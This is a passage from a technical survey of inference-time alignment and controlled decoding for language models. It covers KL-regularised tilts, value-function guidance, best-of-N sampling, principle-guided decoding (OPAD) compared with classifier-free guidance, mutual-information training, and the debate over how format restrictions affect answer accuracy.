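A program that scores only the current token gives both openings the same score, so it leaves each at 50%. It applies the factor of 9 later, and only 74% of its replies are polite. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is 0.42 bits, but a weaker exact tilt would reach 74% with a divergence of only 0.18 bits.

Local masking makes the same error, because it also rescales after every token. A local score is exact only in special cases, such as the first section's bonus for opening braces if the reward depends only on the first token.

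### Estimating what a prefix is worth

Computing g exactly is at least as hard as computing h, so decoders estimate it. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) use a value function, a second network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished text. In one version, the base model writes many outputs, a reward function scores them, and the network learns to predict each output's score from its prefixes. During generation, the program multiplies the network's prediction for each possible next token by a strength setting and adds the result to the frozen base model's logit for that token.

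This network predicts the average reward, but the exact tilt depends on the average of exp(r/β). Suppose a safe token and a risky token are equally probable. The safe token always leads to a reward of 0.5, while the risky one leads to a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and to 0 otherwise. With a β of 0.2, a decoder guided by average reward picks the risky token 38% of the time, while one that follows the exact tilt picks it 83% of the time. The higher figure is correct because the decoder will also steer the later tokens, which raises the probability of a reward of 1 well above 0.4.

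Zhou and colleagues therefore train their network to predict the whole distribution of final rewards. If answers are only right or wrong, the network is a classifier that estimates the probability c of a right answer, and g is c × exp(1/β) + (1 − c). The same network works for any β, and they used one with 1 billion parameters to steer a model with 70 billion. On grade-school mathematics problems, the method was more accurate than two methods based on average reward and stayed closer to the base model. The choice of average mattered less when the model had to find a path through a graph, where Mudgal and colleagues' method did about as well.

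Running a value function on every token in the vocabulary is slow. The usual shortcut, described in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026), is to score only the few tokens with the highest probability under the base model. The method in *ETS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use a value function. It samples several candidate continuations, completes each one a few times, averages exp(r/β) over the completions and picks a candidate with probability proportional to its average. It does this at a few points in the text, typically four or eight. The result converges to the exact tilt as the numbers of candidates and completions grow.

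The reward in these tests was 1 if an answer matched the majority of the model's own sampled answers and 0 otherwise. On four benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming, Qwen3-8B averaged 60.6% without guidance and 69.3% with it, compared with 66.0% after reinforcement learning. However, guided generation took 7.4 times as long as ordinary generation. A faster variant, in which a small model wrote the completions, averaged 66.5% in 5.3 times the ordinary time. Picking the best of several full answers gave almost the same result, averaging 66.3% in 5.2 times the ordinary time.

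These methods need only a function that scores text, so the same program can be used for different goals. *DeAL* (Huang, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) treats decoding as a guided search and applies it to required keywords, length limits, harmlessness and helpfulness.

### Reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference

If no reward is above zero, a program can sample from the tilted distribution t by drawing an output x from the base model, accepting it with probability exp(r(x)/β), and otherwise trying again. For a hard constraint, the acceptance probability is 1 or 0, so the procedure is ordinary rejection sampling.

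Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, similarly interpret the tilt as a Bayesian update, with the base distribution as the prior, the reward as the evidence, and t as the posterior. If r(x) is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, t is the model's distribution over texts conditioned on inoffensiveness. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is then variational inference, which searches for the trainable model closest to the posterior. Rejection sampling and other decoding methods draw from the posterior without training.

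This view distinguishes a wrong target, which results when the reward does not capture what people want, from training that fails to reach a correct target.

Without the penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the outputs with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward measured human preferences perfectly. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) observed this collapse in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* when they trained GPT-2, without a penalty, to write text that a classifier would label "very positive". The model produced phrases such as "highest quality performance performance performance".

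A second version included a KL penalty, but two texts still made up about 80% of its 10,000 samples. One of them, a sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism, appeared 4,418 times. This repetition shows that training missed the target distribution, the tilted version of GPT-2. Because the reward was 1 or 0, that distribution would repeat a sentence only as often as GPT-2 did among its own very positive texts.

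The Bayesian view leaves other problems open. A reward model only approximates human preferences, and a trained model can learn to exploit its mistakes. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory offers little help in choosing β and does not explain why average reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in earlier experiments. The tilt formula predicts that pattern in the simple case where the rewards of the base model's outputs follow a normal distribution. If their standard deviation is σ, tilting raises the average reward by σ²/β at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the divergence. However, this result applies to exact tilts of different strengths, and a partly trained model is not necessarily an exact tilt.

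### Constraints on averages

Generation with Distributional Control, which Khalifa and colleagues introduced in the same paper, doesn't require the developer to choose β. Instead, the developer states what share of outputs should have an attribute, and the method looks for the distribution that meets this target with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. The target can apply to the outputs as a whole, such as half of all biographies being about women.

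Let φ(x) be 1 if output x has the attribute and 0 otherwise. Khalifa and colleagues use a standard theorem, which states that the closest distribution is a tilt:

t(x) = p(x) × exp(λφ(x)) / Z

The number λ is whatever value produces the required share. With several attributes, each has its own λ, and the exponents add up. For any other distribution c that meets the same targets, the theorem also gives:

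KL(c||p) = KL(c||t) + KL(t||p)

This is the general form of the earlier split between the price of a hard constraint and the avoidable distortion.

Suppose that 10% of the base model's outputs have the attribute and the target is 50%. The odds have to rise from 1:9 to 1:1, so exp(λ) is 9. Each output with the attribute becomes five times as probable, and each output without it becomes 5/9 as probable. The divergence is 0.5 × log₂(5) + 0.5 × log₂(5/9), or 0.74 bits. The table shows the same calculation for other targets.

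| Required share | Factor on the odds | KL(t\|\|p) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0 bits |
| 25% | 3 | 0.13 bits |
| 50% | 9 | 0.74 bits |
| 90% | 81 | 2.54 bits |
| 99% | 891 | 3.21 bits |
| 100% | infinite | 3.32 bits |

Raising the attribute's frequency from 10% to 50% takes less than a quarter of the divergence needed for it to appear in every output. Going from 99% to 100% adds only 0.11 bits but turns the soft constraint into a hard one.

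The program finds λ by drawing a large sample from the base model and adjusting λ until the reweighted sample has the required share. The formula describes the target but gives no direct way to sample from it, so Khalifa and colleagues train a second model to imitate the target. This training minimises KL(t||π), while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(π||t). The section on diversity compares the two directions.

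The main experiment used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. Of the biographies this model generated, 7.4% were about women. Raising that share to the target of 50% requires multiplying the odds by about 12.5, which gives a divergence of 0.93 bits from the fine-tuned model. The trained model reached about 36%. In another test with four simultaneous targets, the share of biographies related to science rose from 1.5% to about 20%, half the target of 40%. When the targets were 100% about scientists and 50% about women, the method reached 75% and 29% respectively.

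The tilt would have met all these targets, so most of the shortfall comes from the second model's imitation of it. In the last test, a quarter of that model's outputs broke a rule that was supposed to hold every time, so the hard constraint became a soft one. A mask would prevent this for a rule that a parser can check, but no mask can ensure that 50% of outputs have a given property.

### A limit on divergence

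A developer can also limit the divergence directly. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) look for the policy with the highest average reward among those with KL(π||p) of at most Δ. The solution is again a tilt, just strong enough for the divergence to reach Δ. In the table's example, a limit of 0.74 bits gives a share of 50%.

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, measure the limit from a different model. Large language models sometimes reproduce passages from copyrighted books in their training data. A small model that has seen only public-domain and openly licensed text is much less likely to do so, but it writes worse. The method keeps the output as close as possible to the large model p without going too far from the safe model, written p_safe here:

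minimise KL(π||p), subject to KL(π||p_safe) ≤ K

Solving this over whole outputs is infeasible, so the program solves it for each token with a share of the budget K. The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities:

π(v | s) ∝ p_safe(v | s)^(1−w) × p(v | s)^w

The symbol ∝ means the program still has to rescale the values to sum to one. The program uses the largest weight w between 0 and 1 that the budget allows. The resulting distribution is also a tilt of the safe model, with the logarithm of p/p_safe as the score. The next section covers a method that uses a similar log-ratio as a reward.

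Suppose only two next words are possible, and the one that continues a famous novel has probability 0.99 under the large model and 0.01 under the safe one. Copying the large model's probabilities would use 6.5 bits of the budget. A weight of 0.5 would give the two words equal probability and use 2.3 bits.

KL divergences add up over tokens, so the whole output stays within K if the divergences at each step sum to no more than K. When the two models assign similar probabilities to the next token, the program carries the unused allowance over to later tokens. It also subtracts an amount called the prefix debt at the start if the large model assigns some words in the prompt a much higher probability than the safe model does. Such a prompt may be the opening of a memorised book, and most of the copying in the tests began early in the output.

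How much the guarantee rules out depends on the budget. A model that copies a passage with certainty diverges from the safe model by the negative logarithm of the passage's probability under the safe model. If the safe model gives each token a probability of 5%, that is about 3 nats per token, so a budget of 3 nats or more per token allows the model to copy the passage word for word. He and colleagues tested budgets from 0.1 to 20 per token. For the larger budgets, evidence that the method limits copying has to come from measuring how much the model copies.

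The evaluation used excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels and six measures of overlap with the original text. It compared settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the large model and the safe one. Llama 3.1 70B paired with a 1.8-billion-parameter safe model scored 0.53 for factual accuracy, the share of claims that web searches supported, and 4.02 out of 5 for fluency. The best competing method, which takes the probabilities of common words from the small model, scored 0.44 and 3.77. The safe model alone scored 0.09 and 3.0. Telling the large model not to reproduce copyrighted text never met the 75% threshold. Generation with the paired models was about 1.1 times slower than with the large model alone.

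The saved budget and the prefix debt both improved the results. But splitting the problem into single tokens can miss the best solution, as it can with masking. The output stays within the limit, but another distribution with the same total divergence from the safe model could be closer to the large model.

### Best-of-N sampling

The simplest way to favour high rewards is to draw N outputs from the base model and keep the one with the highest reward. This method, best-of-N sampling, needs neither training nor access to the model's probabilities. Its KL divergence from the base model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 2.0 bits for 10 samples and 5.2 bits for 100.

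In the example with the 10% attribute, the best of seven outputs has the attribute unless all seven lack it, so the share is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. If the program breaks ties at random, the result is exactly a tilt that multiplies the odds of the attribute by 9.8. With more than two reward levels, best-of-N is usually only close to a tilt. Importance weighting, which gives each of the N samples a weight of exp(r/β), approximates the tilt more directly. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) studies how to measure the divergence using only such a sample.

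Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-N and the KL-limited optimum become equivalent for long outputs if the model draws each token independently and the reward is a sum of single-token scores. The equivalence requires N = exp(Δ) samples, where Δ is the KL limit in nats. They also prove that any method with nearly the optimal reward under the same limit must be close to the KL-limited optimum in KL divergence, which helps explain why best-of-N often does as well as more complicated methods.

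Language models do not draw tokens independently. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to Markov models, in which each token depends on a fixed number of previous ones. The reward is now a sum of scores for neighbouring states. A program can compute g exactly for these models, as it can h. As the output gets longer, the divergence per token between best-of-N and the tilt goes to zero, although the total divergence may not.

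For single-token outputs, the paper shows that the two distributions are identical only if the rewards follow a particular exponential curve. No finite vocabulary satisfies this condition exactly.

Despite these theorems, best-of-N is an impractical substitute for strong tilts of long texts, because N grows exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token output needs about 22,000 samples. The theorems also assume outputs much longer than the model's memory, but a current language model's context window usually holds its entire reply. Mudgal and colleagues reduce the number of samples by sampling several candidates for each short block of text, keeping the one their value function rates highest, and continuing from it. In their experiments, this matched the reward of ordinary best-of-N with as little as a tenth of the samples.

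## Divergence as a reward: principle-guided decoding

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty discourages divergence from the base distribution unless the reward outweighs the penalty. *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OPAD, a decoding method that uses a divergence from the base distribution as the reward. In the paper's opening example, a model told to act as a charismatic poet still gives a direct, ordinary answer. OPAD assumes that the instruction moved the probabilities in the right direction but not far enough, so it extends the shift at every token.

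The method needs a model that knows enough to answer the request but only partly follows the principle when asked. Zhu and colleagues write that a model that lacks the knowledge needs training instead.

### Two passes and a ratio

At each step, the program runs the network twice on the text so far, once with the principle in the prompt and once without it. The first pass gives the principle-conditioned distribution, p_c, which Zhu and colleagues call the "constrained policy" although it forbids no output. The second gives the base distribution, p. The reward for a possible next token v is the log-ratio of the two:

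r(v) = log(p_c(v | s) / p(v | s))

Here, s is the user's request plus the text so far. The reward is positive for tokens the principle makes more likely, negative for those it makes less likely, and zero for the rest. Its average under p_c is KL(p_c || p), the divergence the principle causes at this step.

OPAD then looks for the distribution π that maximises the average reward minus a penalty for leaving p_c:

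(average of r(v) under π) − β × KL(π || p_c)

The solution is a tilt of p_c, by the formula in the previous section. Substituting the log-ratio for the reward gives the token rule:

π(v | s) ∝ p_c(v | s)^(1 + 1/β) × p(v | s)^(−1/β)

The table applies this rule to a vocabulary of three tokens. The principle slightly lowers the first token's probability, leaves the second's unchanged and doubles the third's.

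| | Without the principle | With the principle | OPAD, β = 2 | OPAD, β = 1 | OPAD, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Second token | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Third token | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| KL divergence from the base distribution | 0 bits | 0.07 bits | 0.18 bits | 0.36 bits | 0.94 bits |

The second token loses probability only through rescaling. A very large β returns the principle-conditioned distribution, while a β near zero gives all the probability to the token with the highest ratio, however unlikely that token is. With greedy decoding, which Zhu and colleagues used in their experiments, the chosen token in this example stays the same until β falls slightly below 1 and the third token overtakes the first.

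### A term that should cancel

The paper's reward formula also includes the log-ratio of the previous token, which Zhu and colleagues add because neighbouring tokens depend on each other. But the previous token is already in the text, so its log-ratio is the same for every candidate. The term therefore multiplies every candidate's weight by the same factor, which rescaling removes, and the printed formula gives the same token rule with or without it.

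Zhu and colleagues nevertheless found a difference in their own ablation, which compared several versions of OPAD with plain principle prompting (sampling from p_c) on dialogue prompts. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the version with only the current token's log-ratio won 30.3% of comparisons and lost 22.0%. Adding the previous token's log-ratio raised wins to 38.3%, with 22.3% losses. For Vicuna-7B, the same addition raised wins from 30.3% to 35.8%. Going back two or three tokens, with smaller weights for the older ones, brought no further gain.

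Under greedy decoding, two equivalent rules should produce identical texts, and an inconsistent judge seems unlikely to create an eight-point gap between them, so the program probably computes something other than the printed formula. For example, it may add each vocabulary token's log-ratio from the previous step to that token's current log-ratio. Those earlier values differ between candidates, so the extra term would favour words that the principle had already made more likely one position earlier. In that case, the win rates for OPAD come from this other rule, and the token rule above only approximates the method.

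### Evidence that the principle was in the prompt

The token rule was already in use under another name. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, took it from image generators, where it makes pictures match their captions more closely. They write it with a guidance strength γ:

π(v | s) ∝ p_c(v | s)^γ × p(v | s)^(1 − γ)

This is OPAD's rule with γ = 1 + 1/β, so β values of 2, 1 and 0.5 correspond to γ values of 1.5, 2 and 3. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary prompting, and setting it to 0 ignores the prompt. Zhu and colleagues do not include classifier-free guidance among their baselines.

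Sanchez and colleagues derive the rule from Bayes' theorem. Suppose someone reads a text and has to guess whether the principle was in the prompt. Each token multiplies the odds that it was by p_c/p. Starting from even odds, the third token in the table raises the probability to 67%, and the first token lowers it to 45%. The log-ratio reward measures the strength of this evidence. Guidance multiplies the base distribution by p_c/p raised to the power γ, so prompting applies the evidence once (γ = 1), and OPAD with a β of 1 applies it twice (γ = 2).

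However, a principle can make a token more likely without that token helping the text follow the principle. If a model responds to a request for harmlessness with stock apologies, guidance produces more of them, even when they don't make the text less harmful.

In one example, Sanchez and colleagues prompted a model with "The dragon flew over Paris, France" and ranked the vocabulary by log-ratio at each step of the continuation. Words about dragons, flying and city landmarks ranked highest, while unrelated places and dates such as "Queensland" and "1913" ranked lowest.

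They also tested the method on GPT4All, an open chatbot, with system prompts that asked for a particular manner, such as a sad response. The second pass used the chatbot's default system prompt, which asks for "an appropriate response", instead of no prompt, so guidance amplified only the difference between the two instructions. In 611 blind votes by 71 people, the preference for guided replies peaked at a γ of 3, where 75% of votes favoured them for following the system prompt. They were about as relevant to the user's question as unguided replies (52% of votes), but became less relevant once γ reached 4.

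The effect on standard benchmarks depended on the task. A γ of 1.5 raised LLaMA-7B's score for predicting the last word of a passage from 73.6% to 81.3% but lowered its score on trivia questions from 56.0% to 52.7%. On programming problems, a γ of 2 reduced a small code model's success rate from 11.0% to 8.6%, although a γ of 1.1 raised it slightly. Stronger guidance also made arithmetic solutions more likely to end in a readable answer, but beyond a certain strength fewer answers were correct.

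### Whether divergence is a sound objective

Zhu and colleagues justify the reward with a proposition about three distributions. The ideal is a model whose replies match P_data, the distribution of replies that people want, which means minimising KL(P_data || P_c). At decoding time, there are no samples of those replies to learn from. The proposition states that maximising KL(P_c || P), the divergence from the base model P, can serve as a substitute under three conditions:

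- The base model is a poor approximation of what people want.
- The principle fits what people want.
- The base model gives some probability to everything that the principle-conditioned model might write.

The proof is a verbal argument that if the base model is far from the target and the principle points towards it, then moving away from the base model in the principle's direction brings the output closer to the target.

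The substitute fails if taken literally. KL(a || p) is largest when the distribution a puts all its probability on p's least likely output. In the three-token example, that means always writing the third token, which gives a divergence of 3.32 bits. If people want the second token 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the base distribution is a poor match but gives every token some probability, so the first and third conditions hold. Yet always writing the third token makes KL(P_data || P_c) infinite, while the unchanged base model has a value of 0.87 bits. The problem is worse for whole texts, where the divergence has no maximum because a longer string of gibberish is always less probable.

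The second condition has to rule out such cases, but the paper doesn't formally define when a principle "aligns well" with the data. If we read the condition strictly enough to exclude gibberish, it nearly assumes the conclusion.

What keeps OPAD from writing gibberish is the penalty for leaving p_c. The average log-ratio under π equals KL(π || p) − KL(π || p_c), so the whole objective can be written as:

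KL(π || p) − (1 + β) × KL(π || p_c)

OPAD rewards divergence from the base distribution with a weight of 1 and penalizes divergence from the principle-conditioned distribution with a weight of 1 + β. Gibberish is improbable with or without the principle, so its penalty exceeds its reward. As β approaches zero, the penalty's weight falls to 1 and this protection disappears. A rare token can then score highest because the principle raised its probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand.

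Reinforcement learning penalises KL(π || p) because the base distribution p is its only safeguard against an imperfect reward. OPAD instead penalises distance from p_c, which also produces fluent text, and uses the change from p to p_c in place of a reward model.

Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, also anchor training to one distribution while pushing two others apart. For each prompt, they divide sampled replies into those with above-average and below-average reward. Training increases an estimated divergence between the two groups, while the trained model remains a tilt of a fixed reference model. They prove that this raises the average reward above the reference model's.

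### Rescaling after every token

Like the token-by-token scoring in the previous section, OPAD's rule generally does not produce the optimal distribution over whole outputs. Suppose a reply can open in two ways, each with probability 0.5 whether or not the principle is in the prompt. After the first opening, the principle changes nothing. After the second, it raises the probability of a certain word from 0.2 to 0.8. With a β of 1, OPAD gives both openings a log-ratio of zero, so each appears half the time. The optimal distribution multiplies the weight of the second opening by 0.8²/0.2 + 0.2²/0.8 = 3.25, so that opening appears 76% of the time.

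Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the difference and prefer local rescaling because it avoids a sum over all possible texts. Sanchez and colleagues incorrectly treat the product of the rescaled steps as the rule for whole texts.

Text from the exact optimum might not read better, because the optimum favours openings after which the principle makes a large difference. For example, a model with a principle about safety might steer the conversation towards subjects where it can be conspicuously careful.

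### OPAD's win rates

Zhu and colleagues tested OPAD on two instruction-following models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They drew 400 random prompts from each of four datasets and used GPT-4 Turbo to judge pairs of replies. Two datasets covered general preferences, one with conversations that test helpfulness and harmlessness and one with posts to summarise. The other two asked for a role or style, such as an experienced researcher, a talk-show host or a sarcastic tone.

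The table shows OPAD's margin on the general datasets, meaning the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a common reinforcement learning algorithm, used here with a reward model. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Best-of-16 is best-of-N sampling with N = 16.

| OPAD's margin over | Summaries, Vicuna | Summaries, Mistral | Dialogue, Vicuna | Dialogue, Mistral |
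|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle prompting | 8.5 | 7.8 | 12.3 | 16.0 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.5 | −7.0 | −11.0 | 3.7 |
| PPO | 13.6 | 13.0 | −6.5 | 6.0 |
| DPO | 20.7 | 15.5 | 0.2 | 5.2 |

OPAD beat principle prompting in all four settings. This is the most relevant comparison because both methods use the same principle. OPAD lost to best-of-16 in two settings and to PPO in one. With 400 prompts, chance alone can produce a margin of about eight points, so only the loss to best-of-16 on dialogue with Vicuna is clear (25.3% wins, 36.3% losses, and the rest ties). Best-of-16 generates 16 full replies, and its reward model was trained on preference data from both tasks.

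The judge's instructions favour OPAD somewhat. Under the dialogue principle, the model had to avoid factual errors, decline dangerous requests with an explanation, keep trying to solve the user's problem, stay on topic and add background information. The judge's criteria were almost the same list, so the test measures how well a reply follows the principle more than how good it is by an independent standard. The paper's PPO and DPO models learned from preference data instead of this list.

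Zhu and colleagues also concede that their first condition may not hold on these two datasets, because instruction-tuned models are already fairly helpful and safe. They attribute OPAD's gains there to principles that explain in detail what helpfulness and safety mean.

The margins were much larger on roles and styles, where the base model is further from what the user wants. The next table shows results for the role-playing dataset at three settings of β. The paper does not name the baseline for these results, but it is probably principle prompting, since the first row nearly matches a separate result against that method.

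| β | Equivalent γ | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 55.5% | 7.3% |
| 1.0 | 2 | 57.0% | 18.8% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 39.0% | 48.8% |

Lowering β from 2 to 1 added 1.5 points of wins and 11.5 points of losses, and at 0.5 OPAD lost more often than it won. A β of 0.5 corresponds to a γ of 3, the strength that people liked best in the GPT4All study. The two results are compatible because both passes in that study had a system prompt, which left less difference to amplify, and the voters scored adherence to the prompt separately from relevance. But a guidance strength that works in one setting may not work in another. Zhu and colleagues used different values even between their own datasets, 1.0 for general preferences and 2.0 for roles and styles, where the log-ratios were more spread out.

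They then repeated the comparison with models of other sizes, using Llama-3-70B-Instruct as a cheaper judge. On role-playing, OPAD's margin over principle prompting was 8 points for Pythia-2.8B, 49 for Vicuna-7B, 31 for Vicuna-13B and 27 for Vicuna-33B. On dialogue, the margins were 8, 16, 22 and 8 points, in the same order. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the smallest model lacks the necessary abilities, while the largest already follows instructions well. Pythia also belongs to a different model family, so size may not be the only reason for its small margins.

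For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had extensive preference training, the margin was 3 points on dialogue and 20 on role-playing. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. If the pattern holds, newer models that follow instructions more reliably will benefit less, except perhaps when the principles are unusual.

The paper also plots the KL divergence from the base Mistral model at each token. OPAD's divergence was much higher than that of the PPO model, especially near the start of a reply. OPAD rewards divergence from the base model, so a high value mainly confirms that the program is optimizing its objective, though Zhu and colleagues read it as a sign that OPAD closes gaps left by reinforcement learning. Lowering β to 0.5 moved the output even further from the base model and made it worse.

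OPAD's second pass increased the time to generate a token on Vicuna from 0.037 to 0.073 seconds, but peak memory use hardly changed. Pan and colleagues note that methods of this kind often need access to a model's internals, which closed systems do not provide. OPAD needs the next-token probabilities under both prompts.

Zhu and colleagues name two limits. When the two distributions barely overlap, the log-ratio is very large for many tokens, so the reward may not capture what matters. Strict adherence to a principle can also make replies formulaic or rigid.

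### Other decoders that use the difference

**Self-contrastive decoding** works with probabilities instead of their logarithms. The version that Zhu and colleagues tested scores each token by p_c + α(p_c − p), where α sets the strength. With an α of 1, the third token in the earlier example gets 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The two methods differ most for rare tokens. If a principle raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01, self-contrastive decoding with an α of 1 gives it a score of 0.019, while OPAD with a β of 1 gives it a weight of 0.1 before rescaling. OPAD can therefore promote words that the model would rarely use, which can improve or worsen the output.

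OPAD won more often than self-contrastive decoding on both general datasets. It lost on dialogue with Pythia-2.8B, by 23.5% to 31.0%, and slightly on role-playing with the two smallest Llama models. Any method of this family can go wrong by repeating the principle's wording in the reply. In one of the paper's samples, the principle was to give "additional background information", and self-contrastive decoding produced a reply about drinking in Ireland that contained the label "Background information:".

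*Linear Alignment* (Gao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) limits divergence by looking for the output with the highest value to the user within a fixed distance of the original. The method approximates value as a linear function of the logits, so the best output is a single step from the original in the direction in which value rises fastest. That direction is unknown, so the method estimates it from the difference between the model's outputs with and without the principle. If the outputs are logits, this difference is the log-ratio plus a constant, and the step has the same form as classifier-free guidance.

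The two methods differ in step length, though. Linear Alignment's basic formula scales the direction to a fixed length, so the limit alone determines how far the output moves. OPAD's adjustment shrinks towards zero at tokens where the principle makes no difference. Zhu and colleagues also object that a straight-line approximation is accurate only for small shifts, so it gives a poor estimate when a principle changes the output a lot. In their tests, OPAD beat Linear Alignment by about nine points on summaries, but the two were almost level on dialogue for both 7-billion-parameter models.

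*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) compares a model trained with DPO to the version from before that training, instead of comparing two prompts. In theory, DPO produces a tilt of the earlier model, so the log-ratio between the two versions equals the learned reward, up to a scale and a constant. This is a reason to decode with the ratio instead of the trained model alone. Suppose the earlier model is eight times as likely to write a bad answer as a good one, and training multiplies the odds of the good answer by 2.7. The trained model is still about three times as likely to write the bad answer, but the ratio is higher for the good one.

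Berdoz and colleagues leave out the KL anchor and always pick the token with the highest ratio, which corresponds to a β of zero in OPAD. By itself, this typically produces degenerate text. Words that grammar requires are probable under both models, so their ratio is close to 1 and rarer words outrank them. A token with almost no probability under the earlier model can get a huge ratio from a tiny increase. The method therefore considers only tokens whose probability under the trained model is at least a set fraction of the top token's. This filter serves the same purpose as the penalty on KL(π || p_c) in OPAD.

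On six preference datasets and four models, the method's replies beat greedy decoding from the trained model in 60% to 99% of comparisons. They beat the better of two sampled replies, a baseline that takes similar computation, in 59% to 95%. A reward model scored the replies, so these results do not directly measure what people prefer.

The same kind of ratio can rank finished replies. Song, Fan and colleagues' *Instantly Learning Preference Alignment via In-context DPO* compares the model's state before and after it sees a few examples in its prompt, and uses the difference to select the best of the model's own replies. Pan and colleagues' MCA replaces the base distribution with the distribution under an adversarial prompt that suppresses a quality, and contrasts it with the distribution under a prompt that promotes that quality.

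### Training on the ratio

These decoders pay for the second pass on every token they write. Training can build the effect of the principle into the weights instead.

Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, train a model so that its replies depend more strongly on the principles in the prompt. Mutual information measures how much one can learn about the principles from the reply. It is the average log-ratio between a reply's probability under the principles it was sampled with and its average probability over all possible sets of principles. This is the log-ratio reward, except that the reference is an average over prompts with various principles instead of a prompt with none.

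The SAMI algorithm first has a language model write principles and their opposites, such as principles calling for concise or long-winded summaries. The model in training then replies to the same request under each set of principles. The program computes the probability of every reply under every set, and training raises the probabilities of matching pairs relative to the others. If a reply has probability 0.03 under its own principles and 0.01 under the opposite ones, the ratio of the first probability to the average of the two is 0.03/0.02, or 1.5. With two sets, this ratio cannot exceed 2, so the reward for a single reply has an upper limit, unlike OPAD's reward.

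Fränken and colleagues warn that too much training on this objective can produce "gibberish". The objective only rewards a reply for revealing which principles were in the prompt, so a meaningless code word would score as well as a good summary. They kept the model near its starting point by making only a few updates in the early rounds. A KL penalty did not help in their first tests.

After three rounds, SAMI's version of Mistral-7B beat the original in 66% of comparisons on requests for help and 77% on harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4 with a correction for length. It also narrowly beat Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model improved almost as much on principles it had not seen in training (67% wins) as on those it had (68%). *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (2024) compared SAMI with DPO on Llama-3.1-8B,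 using replies from the stronger instruction-tuned version as training data. SAMI's replies followed the principles better in 57.5% of comparisons.

Several methods from 2026 use the ratio in self-distillation, where a model (the student) learns from a copy of itself (the teacher) that has extra information in its prompt. The student generates a text without this information, and the teacher, which has it, computes the probability of each token in that text. Training raises the probability of tokens to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student did and lowers the others. The aim is to close the gap between the two distributions, so that the student matches p_c without the prompt. OPAD instead keeps the prompt and goes beyond p_c.

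Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PR-OPD*, question how much a model can learn from token probabilities. They added a "skill" to the prompt, a short list of rules that the model wrote after reviewing its own attempt at a task. This raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate in a simulated web shop from 42.2% to 56.2%. But when the model reread its own replies from a simulated household, adding the skill changed the probabilities of fewer than a quarter of the tokens, and of almost none of those that named an action. It changed the network's internal activations for more than 80% of the tokens.

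Li and colleagues therefore trained the student to match the teacher's activations. In the web shop, the student then succeeded in 67.2% of 128 test episodes, compared with 55.5% for reinforcement learning on the final result alone. SDAR, which adds a signal from token probabilities, reached 56.3%, one episode more than reinforcement learning alone.

The small change in probabilities may partly reflect how it was measured. The teacher processes reasoning that the student has already generated, and that reasoning largely determines the action that follows. When the model generates its own text with the skill in the prompt, a few different words early on can lead to a different action, and a decoder such as OPAD could amplify those differences.

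## Effects on the correctness of answers

Language models sometimes get fewer answers right when they have to reply in a fixed format. Researchers disagree about whether the mask causes this loss or whether asking for the format is enough to cause it.

### The dispute over format restrictions

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five models under three kinds of restriction. The strictest was JSON mode, a setting that makes a model return valid JSON. The second was an instruction in the prompt to use JSON, XML or YAML. In the loosest, the model answered in ordinary prose and then converted its answer to the required format.

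The three reasoning tasks were GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems; Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of four names; and Shuffled Objects, in which it tracks objects through a series of swaps. Accuracy on these tasks was usually lower under stricter restrictions, but converting a finished prose answer to the required format hardly reduced it. On classification tasks, such as choosing among 49 diagnoses, JSON mode often did as well as prose or better, perhaps because it narrowed the choice of answers.

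Some of the loss occurred because, on Last Letter, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before reasoning.

The company .txt, which makes the Outlines library and has a commercial interest in structured generation, published a reply. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected that the prompts differed between the conditions. One JSON-mode prompt for Last Letter never mentioned JSON or the field names, and it told the model to use "the tool" without describing any tool.

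Kurt also objected to the parsing. Tam and colleagues used a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract the final answer from each reply. On one set of recorded prose replies from Llama 3 8B, measured accuracy was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with Claude, and 61% with a few hand-written patterns. The score for prose therefore depended heavily on how lenient the parser was.
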